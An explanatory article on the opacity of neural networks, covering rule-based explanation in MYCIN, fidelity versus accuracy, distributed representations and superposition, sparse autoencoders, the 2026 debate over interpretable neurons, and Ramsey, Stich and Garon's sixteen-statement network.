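# Why neural network decisions are hard to explain, and when explanation matters more than accuracy

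## What a neural network is and what counts as explaining its decision

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs, such as sensor readings or the pixels of an X-ray image, into an output, such as a warning or a diagnosis, through many simple calculations that feed into one another. A procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs come close to the right answers on a collection of examples, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. Trained networks often predict well, but users usually cannot tell from a network's numbers why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have complained about this since the late 1980s, especially in *safety-critical* systems, whose failure can kill, injure or cause great damage. Some argue that in such systems an explanation can matter more than a few extra points of accuracy.

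### Units, weights and training

The calculations take place in *units*, also called neurons because the design began as a simple model of brain cells. Input units hold the data, output units hold the result, and *hidden units* sit between them. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. If the weight is negative, activity in the sending unit inhibits the receiving unit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism* explains.

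A hidden or output unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection and adds up the products, together with a constant, the *bias*. It then puts the total through an *activation function*, which typically squeezes it into a fixed range. In the notation of Dybowski and Gant (2001), in *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks*, a unit with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$ computes

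$$y = f\left(w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i\right), \qquad f(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}$$

where the $w_i$ are the weights, $w_0$ is the bias, and $f$ (here the logistic function) gives a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a single unit predicts whether an electric motor will soon fail. It has two inputs, vibration and temperature, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights 3 and 2 and a bias of −4. When both inputs are 1, the total is −4 + 3 + 2 = 1, and the logistic function turns that into 0.73, which an engineer could read as a 73% chance of failure. A unit like this is easy to understand because vibration counts for more than temperature, and neither can raise the output above 0.5 by itself. Dybowski and Gant point out that a network with no hidden units, a logistic output and the usual training is the same as logistic regression, an established statistical method.

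Hidden units are where the trouble starts. With one layer of $m$ hidden units the formula becomes

$$y = f\left(w^{(2)}_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w^{(2)}_j\, f\Big(w^{(1)}_{0j} + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w^{(1)}_{ij} x_i\Big)\right)$$

Vibration now reaches the output through every hidden unit. Because the activation function is curved, vibration's effect through any one unit depends on the values of the other inputs. Even a network with 25 inputs and 10 hidden units has 271 weights and biases. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) described networks with millions of them as not uncommon, and large language models have billions. People accept this complexity because a network with two layers of weights and enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function.

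Training starts with random weights, feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the motor above kept running without trouble, so the right answer was 0, but the unit gave 0.73. Under a common measure of error, each weight falls by the error times its input times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weights drop to 2.93 and 1.93 and the bias to −4.07, and the same readings now give 0.69. Training repeats this many thousands of times over many examples. Training networks with hidden units became practical only in the mid-1980s, when several researchers independently found *backpropagation*, a method that works out which way to move each weight in every layer. Each weight reaches its final value because that value helped reduce the error, and no step of the procedure records a reason.

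### A program that could list its reasons

Unlike neural networks, expert systems applied rules to imitate specialists. MYCIN, a 1970s program, advised doctors on infections using if-then rules from medical experts. Under Rule 009, for example, MYCIN concluded with a certainty of 0.8 that an organism was *Neisseria* if it was round (a coccus) and tested negative in the Gram stain, a laboratory dye test.

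*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN answered questions about its own workings. In one example, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient caught the infection outside hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the family that includes *E. coli*. It has already established the three facts about the organism. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN states its larger goal, which is to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to learn where an earlier finding came from. For the finding about oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 027. For the Gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

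MYCIN could do all this because it kept a record of its goals, the rules it tried for each one, and the reason whenever a rule failed. It could also explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion, by reporting what had kept the relevant rules from applying. (Rule 009 needs a coccus, for instance, and this organism was a rod.) An explanation could be as simple as a rule printed in English. MYCIN could describe its actions and the facts it held, but it could not tell a doctor why Rule 009 was good medicine, because the program didn't contain the experts' reasons for the rule.

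An engineer can also print out every weight in a network and the activity of every unit. That list would be a complete and correct record of how the network produced its output, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation. Nearly all the numbers contribute to every answer, and a single number need not correspond to a condition like "the organism is a rod", because networks tend to store what they have learned as a *distributed representation*, with each item spread over many units or weights. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this an inherent defect, with the knowledge present but "concealed in a large amount of connections".

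### Explanation, accuracy and fidelity

An *explanation* here is a statement, in terms its user understands, of what led a system to an output or of how the system behaves in general. A true record of the calculation is not enough if the user can't understand it. A *local* explanation covers one output, for example that this motor set off the warning because its vibration and temperature were both at the top of the scale. A *global* explanation covers the whole system, for example that the unit gives a warning only when vibration and temperature are both high. Tickle, Golea and colleagues (1997) complained in *The truth is in there* that networks could explain neither a specific decision nor their knowledge as a whole.

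Explaining an output in this sense does not justify it. Ras and colleagues note that a person can understand how a network reached a result and still reject it. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that technical methods cannot supply the reasons that justify an output, and that these have to come from the people who chose the data and the design.

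There are two main ways to get an explanation. One is to use an *interpretable model*, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree, whose actual workings people can read. The other is to train a network and then produce a *post hoc* explanation of it without changing it. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, studied post hoc methods that identify the inputs behind an output. Some of these methods give each input a score for its contribution, called an *attribution*. Camburu also studied networks that generate a sentence of explanation along with each answer. The sentence is another output of the same weights, so it does not make the network an interpretable model. Camburu found that such networks could generate contradictory explanations, such as that there is a dog in an image and that there is no dog in the same image.

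Whenever the explanation is a separate thing from the model, someone has to check whether it is true of the model. Zhou's definitions help here. They concern rules that stand in for a trained network, which is what *rule extraction* produces. Write $f_N(x)$ for the network's output on a case $x$, $f_R(x)$ for the output of the rules, and $h(x)$ for the right answer. Over a set of test cases,

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - P\big(f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\big), \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - P\big(f_R(x) \neq h(x)\big)$$

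*Fidelity* is agreement with the network, and *accuracy* is agreement with the truth. (The network has an accuracy of its own, with $f_N$ in place of $f_R$.)

Making a set of rules more accurate can lower its fidelity, which is how often it matches the network's outputs. If a network correctly classifies 90 of 100 motors as sound or failing, rules that copy every output have a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. If the rules are then changed to correct six of the network's ten mistakes, accuracy rises to 96% and fidelity falls to 94%. Zhou argues that anyone who means to use the rules instead of the network should want accuracy, while anyone who wants to understand the network should want fidelity and ignore accuracy.

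For example, suppose the network classifies a motor as healthy and the motor burns out the next day. A faithful explanation might be that the temperature was normal and the network gives almost no weight to vibration. This explanation is correct even though the network's answer was wrong, and an engineer can act on it. Rules that correctly predicted the burn-out would have hidden the fault in the network.

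Both measures can mislead. If one motor in a hundred fails, a system that never gives a warning is 99% accurate, so engineers also measure *recall* (the share of real failures it catches) and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of sound motors it flags). Fidelity compares only outputs. If current and temperature rose and fell together in every test case, rules based on temperature could match the outputs of a network that relied on current. Their measured fidelity would be perfect, but they would mislead people if a cooling fan broke and the two readings no longer moved together.

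### Who asks, and for what

What would satisfy one person may be useless to another. McDermid and colleagues sort the people who want explanations by their purpose, by when they need an answer, and by whether the answer should be local or global. Ras and colleagues add more detail on the engineers who build and repair the system. Put into plain questions, the needs look roughly like this:

| Who asks | Question | When | Kind of explanation |
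|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as a pilot or a doctor | Should I act on this output? | At the moment of decision | Mostly local |
| Engineer | Why does it go wrong, and what should I change? | During development and after faults | Local and global |
| Regulator | Is this system fit for use? | Before anyone relies on it | Global |
| Accident investigator | What led to this event, and could it happen again? | Afterwards | Local and global |
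| Patient | Why this result for me, and can I contest it? | At the decision or later | Local |

The patient is easy to forget because it is usually a doctor who uses the machine. *Human Issues in the use of Pattern Recognition*, which discusses networks that vet credit applications, explicitly counts the applicant as a user of the system, along with the clerk at the keyboard.

An experiment by McDermid and colleagues shows how an explanation might help a regulator. They trained two networks to predict whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks had similar accuracies, 86.5% and 87.1%, but different attribution scores. The slightly more accurate network gave more importance to the patient's age and gender, while the other gave these almost none and relied more on factors a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's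 breaths and the ventilator's mode. This does not prove that the less accurate network is fairer, and McDermid and colleagues warn that ignoring gender can even make bias worse. The difference helps a regulator decide what to ask next, but it gives an individual patient very little information.

The time needed to produce an explanation also matters. The scores took a minute or two to compute on a modest computer, which is fast enough for a regulator but far too slow for a pilot in an emergency. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for developers of safety-critical systems, Ward similarly distinguishes projects that must be able to explain an accident after it happens from those that cannot permit an accident at all and so need to predict the system's behaviour beforehand.

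### How the complaint arose

People wanted explanations from AI systems before neural networks made them hard to provide. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) traces this demand to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, whose builders found that they needed explanations to test their programs and to win users' trust. Backpropagation then made neural networks popular again, and people began to consider them for the same sort of work, although they had no explicit rules to print as an explanation. According to Zhou, the first attempt to extract rules from a network came at the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant built an expert system with a network as its knowledge base and needed a way to explain its inferences.

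The worry about safety dates back to at least 1990, when Johnson, Hallam and Picton wrote in *Safety critical neural computing* that conventional networks "cannot explain their output". By the middle of the decade, the complaint was common. Baron (1994) used the phrase "black boxes" in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, and Thrun wrote in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* that networks had "often been criticized" for this.

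Andrews, Diederich and Tickle gave the standard statement in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (1995), where they wrote that without "some form of explanation capability" the full potential of trained networks may not be realised. This is milder than the line from 1990. It concerns what people lose when a network comes without an explanation and leaves open whether someone can provide one; most of the survey covers techniques for doing so. Andrews and colleagues also proposed four tests for the extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Consistency means that rules from different training runs classify cases alike, and they measured comprehensibility by the number and length of the rules. Zhou still called this the prevailing framework nine years later. Ras and colleagues also cite the survey for the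 point that an explanation has to be unambiguous, above all in safety-critical work. The usual examples are predicting motor failure, flight control, nuclear plant control and support during surgery, which differ widely in how long anyone has to read an explanation before acting on it.

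## How a network stores what it has learned

People who call neural networks unreadable usually mean that what a network has learned is stored as numbers and distributed across many of them. The numerical form causes little trouble by itself. Most of the difficulty comes from the distribution, though researchers have recently begun to dispute how serious that difficulty is.

### Numbers and distribution

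Knowledge is *numerical* when a system stores it as quantities that a calculation combines, rather than as written rules like MYCIN's. The single unit that predicts motor failure stores its knowledge this way and is still easy to read. A linear formula with fifty inputs is longer but no harder to understand. Every input has its own weight, and a rise of 0.1 in vibration adds the same amount to the total whatever the other readings are. The main difficulty is that when two inputs always rise and fall together, training can divide the weight between them in many ways.

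In a *local* representation, each thing a network represents has its own unit. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this arrangement easy to understand because "the structure of the physical network mirrors the structure of the knowledge". In a *distributed* representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

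In a distributed representation, each thing is represented by many units, and each unit helps represent many things. A control panel that lights twelve lamps for a fire and twelve others for a flood meets only the first condition. Each lamp has one meaning, so seeing any one of them is enough to identify the alarm. In a 1991 survey of what people meant by "distributed", the philosopher Tim van Gelder called the first condition extension and the second superposition, and argued that superposition was the more important idea. Paul Smolensky had made a similar point about concepts in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). On his account, the concepts people use to describe a task correspond to patterns over many units, and each unit belongs to many such patterns, so a single unit may respond to something that no word describes.

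A distributed code can still be readable. Suppose a boiler shows 16 conditions by lighting four lamps in different combinations. The code is fully distributed, because each condition is a pattern over all four lamps and each lamp helps to show every condition. A technician can read it easily because the manufacturer printed a key in the manual, whereas training a network produces a code without a key.

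### Facts that share weights

Hinton and colleagues apply the same idea to the connections. A pattern that isn't active does not exist anywhere in the network. Training has set the weights so that the network can re-create it, but each weight helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to where a single memory is stored.

Hinton and colleagues give an example: if you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you'll probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A simple network that does this could have one unit for what all apes have in common and a separate unit for each species, representing what is peculiar to it. Hinton and colleagues would use a group of units in place of each single one. Every unit connects to an output for "likes onions", and every weight starts at 0.

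For a chimpanzee, the shared ape unit and the chimpanzee unit are both 1, the output is 0, and the correct output is 1. With a step size of 0.5, the training rule raises both weights to 0.5, and the output for chimpanzees becomes 1. The output for gorillas rises to 0.5, although no training example involved gorillas. Suppose the next example is that gibbons don't like onions. Their output is also 0.5 and should be 0, so the shared weight falls to 0.25 and the gibbon weight to −0.25. If training alternates between the two examples until both outputs are correct, the shared weight settles at 1/3, the chimpanzee weight at 2/3 and the gibbon weight at −1/3. The output for gorillas ends at 1/3, lower than after the first example but higher than at the start, as Hinton and colleagues describe.

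The fact that chimpanzees like onions is stored in two weights. One of them also helps store the fact about gibbons and is the only basis for the guess about gorillas, so an engineer who changed it to correct one of these outputs would alter all three. Ramsey, Stich and Garon later built a network that stored sixteen propositions in one set of weights, and used it to make a philosophical argument about this overlap.

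Hinton and colleagues saw shared weights as a strength because sharing lets a network generalise to new cases and recover a whole item from a partial or slightly wrong description. Training can also add a new item without wiping out the old ones if it changes very many weights very slightly, since the small changes add up for the intended pattern and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones. They still expected separate modules for very different kinds of things, with distributed representations inside each module.

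### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

A second obstacle to reading weights has nothing to do with how many facts share them. Take a layer of hidden units whose activation function is tanh, which squeezes any total into the range from −1 to 1 and treats the two signs alike, so that $\tanh(-r) = -\tanh(r)$. Suppose one of these units has a weight of 3 from vibration, 2 from temperature, a bias of −4 and an outgoing weight of 1.5. When both readings are 1, it contributes

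$$1.5 \times \tanh(-4+3+2) = 1.5 \times 0.76 = 1.14$$

to the next layer. Now reverse every sign, so that the weights are −3 and −2, the bias is 4 and the outgoing weight is −1.5. The contribution is −1.5 × tanh(−1), which is again 1.14, and the two versions agree for every other pair of readings as well. An engineer who looked only at the weight from vibration would see 3 in one network and −3 in the other.

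Each of the $h$ units in a layer can have its signs reversed independently, which gives $2^h$ versions. The units can also trade places, together with their connections, in $h!$ orders. So a layer of $h$ tanh units has

$$h! \cdot 2^h$$

weight settings that compute exactly the same function (provided that no two units are duplicates and none is idle). For three units that is 6 × 8 = 48. For ten it is 3,628,800 × 1,024, or about 3.7 billion. Logistic units give the same count, although reversing one of them also requires a change to a bias in the next layer. Many newer networks use the *ReLU*, an activation function that leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU unit does not allow the sign reversal, but doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes nothing, and any other positive factor works equally well. The number of equivalent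 settings is then infinite.

Training starts from random weights, so chance determines which version it produces. All 3.7 billion versions are the same network with its units reordered or the signs of their weights reversed, just as a spreadsheet keeps its meaning if someone reorders the columns and records profits as negative losses. An engineer therefore needs to understand only one version. Reversing the signs also leaves the product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights unchanged (3 × 1.5 and −3 × −1.5 are both 4.5). The symmetry means that a single weight can't be interpreted by itself, but it doesn't settle whether people can interpret a unit together with its connections.

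### Combining features and overlapping them

Whether units are readable depends on which kind of distributed code a network uses. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the phrase covers two different strategies, composition and superposition, and shows them with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe about units that represent coloured shapes. With four shapes in four colours, there are 16 objects to represent:

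| Code | Units needed | What one unit stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One object, such as a green square |
| Compositional | 8 | One colour or one shape |
| Dense | 4 | Nothing in particular, as in the boiler's lamps |

The compositional code is distributed, because two units represent a green square and the "green" unit is also active for green circles. It is still easy to read, because people can learn what the eight units mean and then understand every combination, including ones they haven't seen. The dense code uses half as many units, but a later unit that adds up weighted inputs can't generally pick out all the green objects from it.

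Olah argues that these strategies use the same limited set of activity patterns. Four on-off units have 16 possible patterns, which can represent either every combination of four features or 16 unrelated things that occur only one at a time. Real features tend to fall in between, because most are absent most of the time and large combinations rarely occur. That leaves patterns free, and a network can use them to store more features than it has units. Researchers who study trained networks now use the word *superposition* only for this kind of storage, a narrower sense than van Gelder's. Each feature is a direction in the units' activity, and the directions overlap.

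### Three features in two units

Suppose a network has to keep track of three faults in a motor, a worn bearing (A), a hot winding (B) and a loose mounting (C), but has only two hidden units to hold them. The activity of two units is a point on a plane, and the best it can do is to give the three features directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_A = (1,\,0), \qquad d_B = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_C = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

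If the strengths of the features are $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$, the activity of the two units is $a = x_A d_A + x_B d_B + x_C d_C$. The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the activity by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding up the results. For the worn bearing this gives

$$d_A \cdot a = x_A - \tfrac12 x_B - \tfrac12 x_C$$

and the other two readings follow the same pattern. Each feature contributes 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to each of the others. This unwanted −0.5 is *interference*. When only one feature is active it does no damage, because a ReLU turns the negative readings into 0 and leaves the right answer.

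| Active features | Activity of the two units | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two equally strong features are active, each reads at half its true strength. If one is much weaker than the other, it is lost. For example, a worn bearing at 1 and a hot winding at 0.4 give readings of 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU sets the negative reading to zero. When all three features are active at equal strength, their directions cancel, and a motor with all three faults gives the same readings as a motor with none.

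How well this works depends on how rare the features are. If each fault is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 3 cases in 10,000, so the network can store a third feature with very few errors. If each is present half the time, the overlap causes errors in half of all cases. Larger networks can store extra features with less interference, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions nearly at right angles, and the interference between any two can be far smaller than 0.5.

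Inspecting this network one unit at a time will confuse the reader, because the first unit has the value −0.5 for both a hot winding and a loose mounting, and the second goes up for one and down for the other. Someone who knows the three directions can read everything in the table, but finding them is the hard part, as it was with the boiler.

### What researchers found in real networks

Units that respond to unrelated things are common and are called *polysemantic*. In the image network InceptionV1, one unit responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used this example to argue that single units are not a natural thing for people to study. It also had raters score how well they could interpret each unit in a small, one-layer language model, on a scale up to 14. The median unit scored 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same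 year, OpenAI used one language model to describe the units of another and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

If superposition is the reason, the remedy is to look for directions instead of units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to do this. It takes the activity $a$ of a layer, turns it into a much longer list of features $f$, and then tries to rebuild the original activity from the list:

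$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 a + b_1), \qquad \hat{a} = W_2 f + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are lists of biases. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

which is the error in the rebuilt activity plus a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, on the total of the features. The penalty pushes most features to 0 for any given input, so that each one is active only rarely. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it.

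The three readings in the motor example, each followed by a ReLU, form a tiny sparse autoencoder. When only the bearing is worn, the features are 1, 0 and 0, and rebuilding the activity from them gives (1, 0), which is exactly right. When the bearing is worn and the winding is hot, the features are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the rebuilt activity is (0.25, 0.43), half the true activity of (0.5, 0.87).

Losses of this kind are serious in practice. Bushnaq (2024) writes in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replaced a language model's activity at one layer with a reconstruction from one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time, the model usually became as bad at predicting the next word as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a decision through several layers requires several such replacements, which may degrade the model further.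 Bushnaq suspects that few people outside the field realised this, because most papers reported the damage as a rise in *loss*, the usual measure of error in a model's predictions, on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model are far harder to achieve. A commenter on the post added that papers often compared using their autoencoders with deleting the activity entirely, which gives misleadingly good scores.

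Sparse autoencoders can also score well on networks that have learned nothing. Researchers trained them on networks with random weights and found that the usual summary measures often couldn't show whether the features reflected anything the network had learned. One possible reason is that the input data already has features in superposition and a random network largely preserves them. The researcher also chooses the number of features, and choosing more tends to split one feature into several finer ones. These problems raise the question of fidelity again, since a sparse autoencoder is a separate model and its features may not be the ones the network uses.

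### The case that units were readable all along

In 2026 several groups went back to studying individual units, which can be done without a second model. They worked mostly with *transformers*, the design behind today's language models. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. The hidden units discussed here are in parts of each layer called MLP blocks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's workings can be described about as sparsely with these units as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

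Nick Cammarata made the boldest version of this argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had co-written some of the research that persuaded people that units were tangled, and part of the essay corrects that work. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to be spread over a set of units for dogs, and they took this as a case of superposition. Cammarata now points out that superposition would require a later unit to read that combination back out, and none does. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata also thinks the unit for cats and cars detects a single feature, a V shape that both share.

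Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with some ordinary improvements to the design, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the retrained version were. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser units, for example one for cars in general where a large version had several for particular kinds of car. They did not pack unrelated things together, which is evidence against the idea that a shortage of units causes superposition.

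In "preliminary audits" of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of *neuron poles* (a unit's positive and negative activity, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle in what units detect to "recursive generalisation", in which a unit develops new jobs from its original one during training. One unit that began by detecting the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", where the two letters are never adjacent.

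The 90% figure is less certain than it looks, as Cammarata says at some length, because it depends on how weak an activation still counts and on what counts as one thing. A unit for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone has to decide whether that is one job or three. Counting by poles also affects the figure. In the motor example, the first unit is positive only for a worn bearing, and the second is positive only for a hot winding and negative only for a loose mounting. Three of the four poles have a single job, although the network is a clear case of superposition. A high share of single-job poles can't rule out superposition by itself, so the retrained image networks are probably better evidence on that point.

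A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer tests. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which divides many of its units into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents run experiments on units and write a short description of each. Using only a unit's description, another model could distinguish passages where the unit fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a unit off and substituted activity simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, because it tests the description against what the model does. The method works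 best when units fire strongly, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some units really are polysemantic.

### Replies, and how many units one token needs

The sparsity result came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, with the permitted rise in loss fixed at the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of units grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed went up steeply:

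| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse in this analysis. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the units in the chosen experts but left intact a further expert that is always on. Counting that expert, they kept about 18%, and ranking all the units together lowers the share only to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the units' apparent tidiness came from how the model sorts tokens before the units receive them. This has not yet been checked in the model Goodfire tested.

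None of this contradicts the 90%, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. It concerns how many units take part, and units can be both numerous and readable. The number still matters a lot to anyone who wants an explanation, because a person who spent five seconds on the description of each of those 286,000 units would need more than two weeks, without sleep, to get through a single token.

Other researchers doubted that the essay changed much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Most of the work also concerns open models.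 In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs, but expects that at least some would. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully, piece by piece, how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

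Superposition may also exist in one part of a model and not in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the hidden units. The stream needs compression much more, since in Llama-3.1-8B more than 450,000 hidden units write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about units while people who study the residual stream still need something like a sparse autoencoder.

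### Readable units, distributed facts

The most useful result for the old idea of distribution comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They studied what a unit contributes when it fires, whereas earlier researchers mostly studied what makes it fire. An active hidden unit in a transformer always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of its activity. Shone and Dunlap translated that list into words with the *J-lens*, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The J-lens averages, over many positions in a text, how small changes in a layer's activity affect what comes later.

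One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the unit looks polysemantic, as if it stood for several unrelated concepts. But in both cases it adds the name "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An automatic description of when the unit fires did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

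The storage is still distributed. The "John" unit serves two unrelated facts, much as the shared ape weight served both chimpanzees and gibbons. Shone and Dunlap also switched units off to see which ones a fact depended on, and they usually had to change many before the model got the fact wrong. But the units involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A fact stored this way has no single location, as Hinton and colleagues said in 1986, but people can make sense of the units that store it.

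Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, began to test how far that helps in practice. They selected units by what made them fire and what they contributed, and used them to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

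## Does this way of storing knowledge make decisions opaque?

A system is *opaque* when people cannot learn why it gave an output, even with full access to its parts. Critics of neural networks often go straight from distributed storage to opacity, but the argument has several steps:

1. What a network knows lies in its weights.
2. No weight or small group of weights stands for a statement, such as "strong vibration means a worn bearing".
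3. To explain a decision is to cite the statements that led to it.
4. So nobody can explain the decision from the network's parts.

This argument doesn't apply to MYCIN because Rule 009 is a statement with its own place in the program, and MYCIN records whether it used the rule. The best-known case involving neural networks comes from three philosophers who trained a very small one.

### A network trained on sixteen statements

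Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a network to judge sixteen statements about animals. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". The network had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, with 73 weights and biases in total. They encoded each statement as sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for the trait. The code for dogs was 11000011, and the code for fur was 00001111. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

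Because the network stores all sixteen statements in the same weights, biases and hidden units, Ramsey and colleagues concluded that "it simply makes no sense to ask" whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer. They trained a second network on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the new fact, whereas a program that keeps its facts in a list would differ only by one added entry.

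Ramsey and colleagues were mainly writing about human belief. In one example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could conclude from either belief that the butler is lying, and people normally assume that there is a fact about which one he relied on. Ramsey and colleagues argue that in a network like theirs, there is no such fact. If human memory works the same way, beliefs as people ordinarily understand them do not exist, but they took no position on whether it does.

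An engineer who wants to know which learned regularity triggered a warning is asking the same question about a machine. Some replies to Ramsey and colleagues don't help the engineer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that networks whose signals run only from input to output are too weak to explain human short-term memory. That objection may defend human beliefs against their argument, but the engineer's network may well be of this type.

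A more useful objection, from Corbi's *Classical and Connectionist Models* (1993), is that ordinary beliefs are not fully separate either. Someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also forgets having unplugged something. People explain one another's decisions despite such overlaps, so some overlap between stored items doesn't by itself rule out explanation.

### Looking for the right statement

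A pattern in the codes for the animals and traits makes the result less surprising. Every trait of dogs and cats has at least four 1s in its code, and every trait of fish has fewer than four. One rule therefore covers all sixteen statements. A statement is true if it pairs a dog or a cat with a trait that has at least four 1s, or a fish with a trait that has fewer. The rule also gives the right answers for "Cats have legs", "Cats have scales" and "Fish have eggs".

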